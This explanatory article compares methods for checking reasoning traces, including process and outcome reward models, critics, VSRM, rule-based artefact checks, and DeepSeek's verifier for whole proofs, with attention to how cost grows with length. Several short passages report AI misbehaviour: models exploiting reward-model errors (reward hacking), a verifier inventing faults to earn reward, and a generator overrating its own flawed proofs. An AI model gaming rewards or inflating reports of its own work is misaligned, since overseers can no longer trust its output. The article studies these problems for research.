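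Self-correction may explain part of the gap. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions have a wrong step but a right answer, and the PRMs were especially poor at predicting the outcome of these solutions. With a larger base model, the ORMs predicted these outcomes better and the PRMs predicted them worse. But if the goal is to check the reasoning, a PRM is right to reject such a solution unless the model later corrected the mistake. The 15.3% includes both corrected and uncorrected mistakes.

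To test whether the ORMs simply recognise right answers, the researchers replaced the steps before the answer with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' accuracy fell sharply, so they use the reasoning too, even if they don't judge each part of it.

Length also made the generative PRM's training data harder to produce. Lee and colleagues kept a critique only if its verdicts matched the step labels, and few long solutions passed this filter. Their measure of the length difference between training and test solutions rose from 0.2 before filtering to 3.1 afterwards. For the generative ORM, whose critiques had to match only one verdict, it rose to 0.5.

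DeltaBench seems to show the opposite. Critics (models that read a whole trace and list its wrong sections) did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and much worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000. PRMs did about equally well at all lengths, though worse than the critics overall. The best critic, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8. It found 57% of the wrong sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were wrong. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 29.2. Today's models would probably do better, but the drop with length matters more here than the scores.

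The two findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues asked for one verdict on the whole solution, while He and colleagues scored each section. A PRM can judge each section equally well at any length and still be less likely to get every section of a longer trace right. He and colleagues counted a section as wrong if its PRM score was more than one standard deviation below the average for the data set. If the scores follow a bell curve, this rule flags about a sixth of all sections however many are actually wrong, which limits what the PRM results can show.

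A PRM might still help a person decide where to look for errors. The section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest contained an error in 49% of traces, and its five lowest-scoring sections included 83% of the errors that five picks could have found. In a trace with 16 sections and at most five errors, five random picks would find 31% of the errors on average. Much weaker PRMs still reached 65% to 70%, partly because some traces have so few sections that five picks cover most of them. On longer traces, five picks cover a smaller share of the sections.

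### Asking for an answer at each cut

A method called VSRM avoids PRMs and critics altogether. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, designed it to train models to stop writing useless steps. It works as follows:

1. A program looks for words such as "however", "so" and "wait", and cuts the trace at the start of the sentence that contains one. It leaves a minimum distance between cuts and skips the opening, where the model restates the problem.
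2. At each cut, the program inserts the marker that ends the model's thinking, so the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far.
3. The model writes N answers, and the share that are correct is the accuracy at that cut.
4. The reward for a section is the change in accuracy from one cut to the next.

If accuracy is 50% before the slip in the algebra solution, 12.5% after it and 75% after the correction, the slip gets −0.375 and the correction gets 0.625. These separate scores record both the slip and the correction, whereas a first-error label or a single score for the whole trace would obscure one of them.

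With K cuts and N answers at each, the method needs about KN answers. If the cue words keep appearing at the same rate, K grows linearly with the length of the trace, and so does the number of calls. The number of generated tokens can also grow linearly, because the model writes only an answer at each cut and not the rest of its reasoning. With eight 300-token answers at each cut and a cut every 276 tokens, the answers contain 8.7 times as many tokens as the trace, whether it has 16 sections or 160. Ordinary rollouts from the same cuts would generate about 60 times as many tokens as the trace for 16 sections and 636 times as many for 160.

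VSRM saves computation by measuring whether the model could answer now, not whether it is on a path that would lead to the answer later. Early in a hard problem, the model may get every answer wrong after good and bad sections alike. Yue and colleagues note that accuracy often stays the same over many steps, which leaves most sections with no reward. In that case, they look a limited number of cuts ahead and give the section a discounted share of the next noticeable change in accuracy. This provides more feedback for training, but a section can get credit for progress that a later one made. Like ordinary rollouts, the method also needs a known answer.

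### Checking what a program can check

Long agent runs contain items that a program can check without a model. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) extract these items, which they call artefacts, and apply fixed rules to them. The rules recompute numerical equalities, match quotations to their sources, and rerun an agent's own tests on the version of the code it tested. No model writes continuations or critiques. A failed check stays on record even if the agent later corrects the mistake.

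The number of checks grows with the number of artefacts, but recomputing a sum takes very little compute compared with writing a paragraph. However, the checks have narrow coverage. In the algebra solution, the rule for equalities could confirm that 7/14 is 1/2 in line 7, but it would probably miss the slip in line 5, which involves an unknown. Xu and colleagues say that passing a check establishes only the property the rule tests.

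As an extra training reward, these checks did at least as well as a model judge in most tests. On HotpotQA, where questions need evidence from several documents, a small Qwen model reached 57.7% accuracy when rewarded only for right answers, 58.3% with a judge's rewards added and 60.2% with the checks' rewards added instead. On mathematical problems with images, the judge did slightly better. The title refers to long horizons, but the runs had at most three to five rounds of interaction. On much longer runs the reward might become too weak to help, because the checks in a run can add at most 1 in total. With equal weights, a failed check lowers the reward by 0.2 if there are five checks, but by only 0.002 if there are 500.

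The table compares the numbers of checks in these studies.

| Study | What one check covers | Checks per trace | Growth with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, annotators | a section | 16 on average | grows, perhaps more slowly than tokens |
| He and colleagues, critics | the whole trace | 1 | none |
| Lee and colleagues, generative ORM | the whole solution | 10 critiques (16 in mathematics) | none |
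| Yue and colleagues | the trace up to a cut | N for each cut | linear if cuts are evenly spaced |
| Xu and colleagues | one artefact | 1 for each artefact | linear in artefacts |

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

DeepSeek first rejected step-level checking and later built another kind of verifier, and it has published its reasons for both decisions. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the first decision, which DeepSeek made early in the development of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The company gave up process rewards because general reasoning has no clearly defined steps and because it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. It also expected a model trained against a process reward model (PRM) to learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes (reward hacking), and retraining the PRM would have required a separate pipeline. DeepSeek also tried a search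 guided by a model that scores partial solutions, but this failed because the scoring model was hard to train.

DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to check the final answer and the format. The check takes one comparison per trace, whatever the length, but leaves the reasoning unchecked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that reliable rules are hard to design for tasks such as creative writing.

Of the reasons given, only the retraining pipeline is clearly about cost. The others concern whether step verdicts would be accurate enough to train on, so the decision doesn't show that step checking was too expensive. The explanation also comes from the company itself, and outsiders can't reproduce the decision.

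### A verifier for whole proofs

Ten months later, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs and judges them. Comparing answers doesn't show whether a proof is valid, so Shao and colleagues trained a verifier that reads the problem and the whole proof, writes an analysis of any faults, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier doesn't score individual steps, so nobody has to define what counts as a step.

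During training, the verifier could receive full reward for giving a bad proof a low score even if the faults it listed did not exist. The researchers trained a second judge to check whether the faults in an analysis were real. That judge's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. DeepSeek also updated the verifier in each round as the generator improved, accepting the repeated retraining it had wanted to avoid with R1.

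Labelling a new proof takes n analyses, plus m second opinions on each analysis that reports a fault, for at most n(1 + m) calls. The proof gets the lowest score from any analysis if enough of the analyses with that score hold up, and it gets 1 if no reported fault holds up. Other proofs go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

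The number of analyses per proof does not depend on the proof's length. In their experiments, Shao and colleagues used 8 for a single attempt, 32 when the model could revise its work, and 64 in their most intensive search. That search starts with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses. In each round it takes the 64 best proofs and writes eight revisions of each. It stops after 16 rounds, or when a proof passes all 64 analyses. These are counts of calls, so converting them into a share of compute would require the length of the analyses.

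A fixed number of analyses may not be enough for longer proofs. If each analysis independently has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, 14 analyses give a 95% chance that at least one finds it. If the chance falls to 2% because the flaw lies deep in a long proof, it takes 149 analyses to reach 95%, and 64 analyses would all miss the flaw 27% of the time. The critics in DeltaBench got worse on longer traces, so the number of analyses needed could well grow with length, even when each takes only one call.

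A generator could save some of this work by checking its own trace, which is already in its cache, but models tend to judge their own work poorly. In DeltaBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write and judge a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They improved this by making honest self-assessment 24% of the generator's reward. The generator then learned to judge its proofs well enough to choose the better ones, but its training required the separate verifier.
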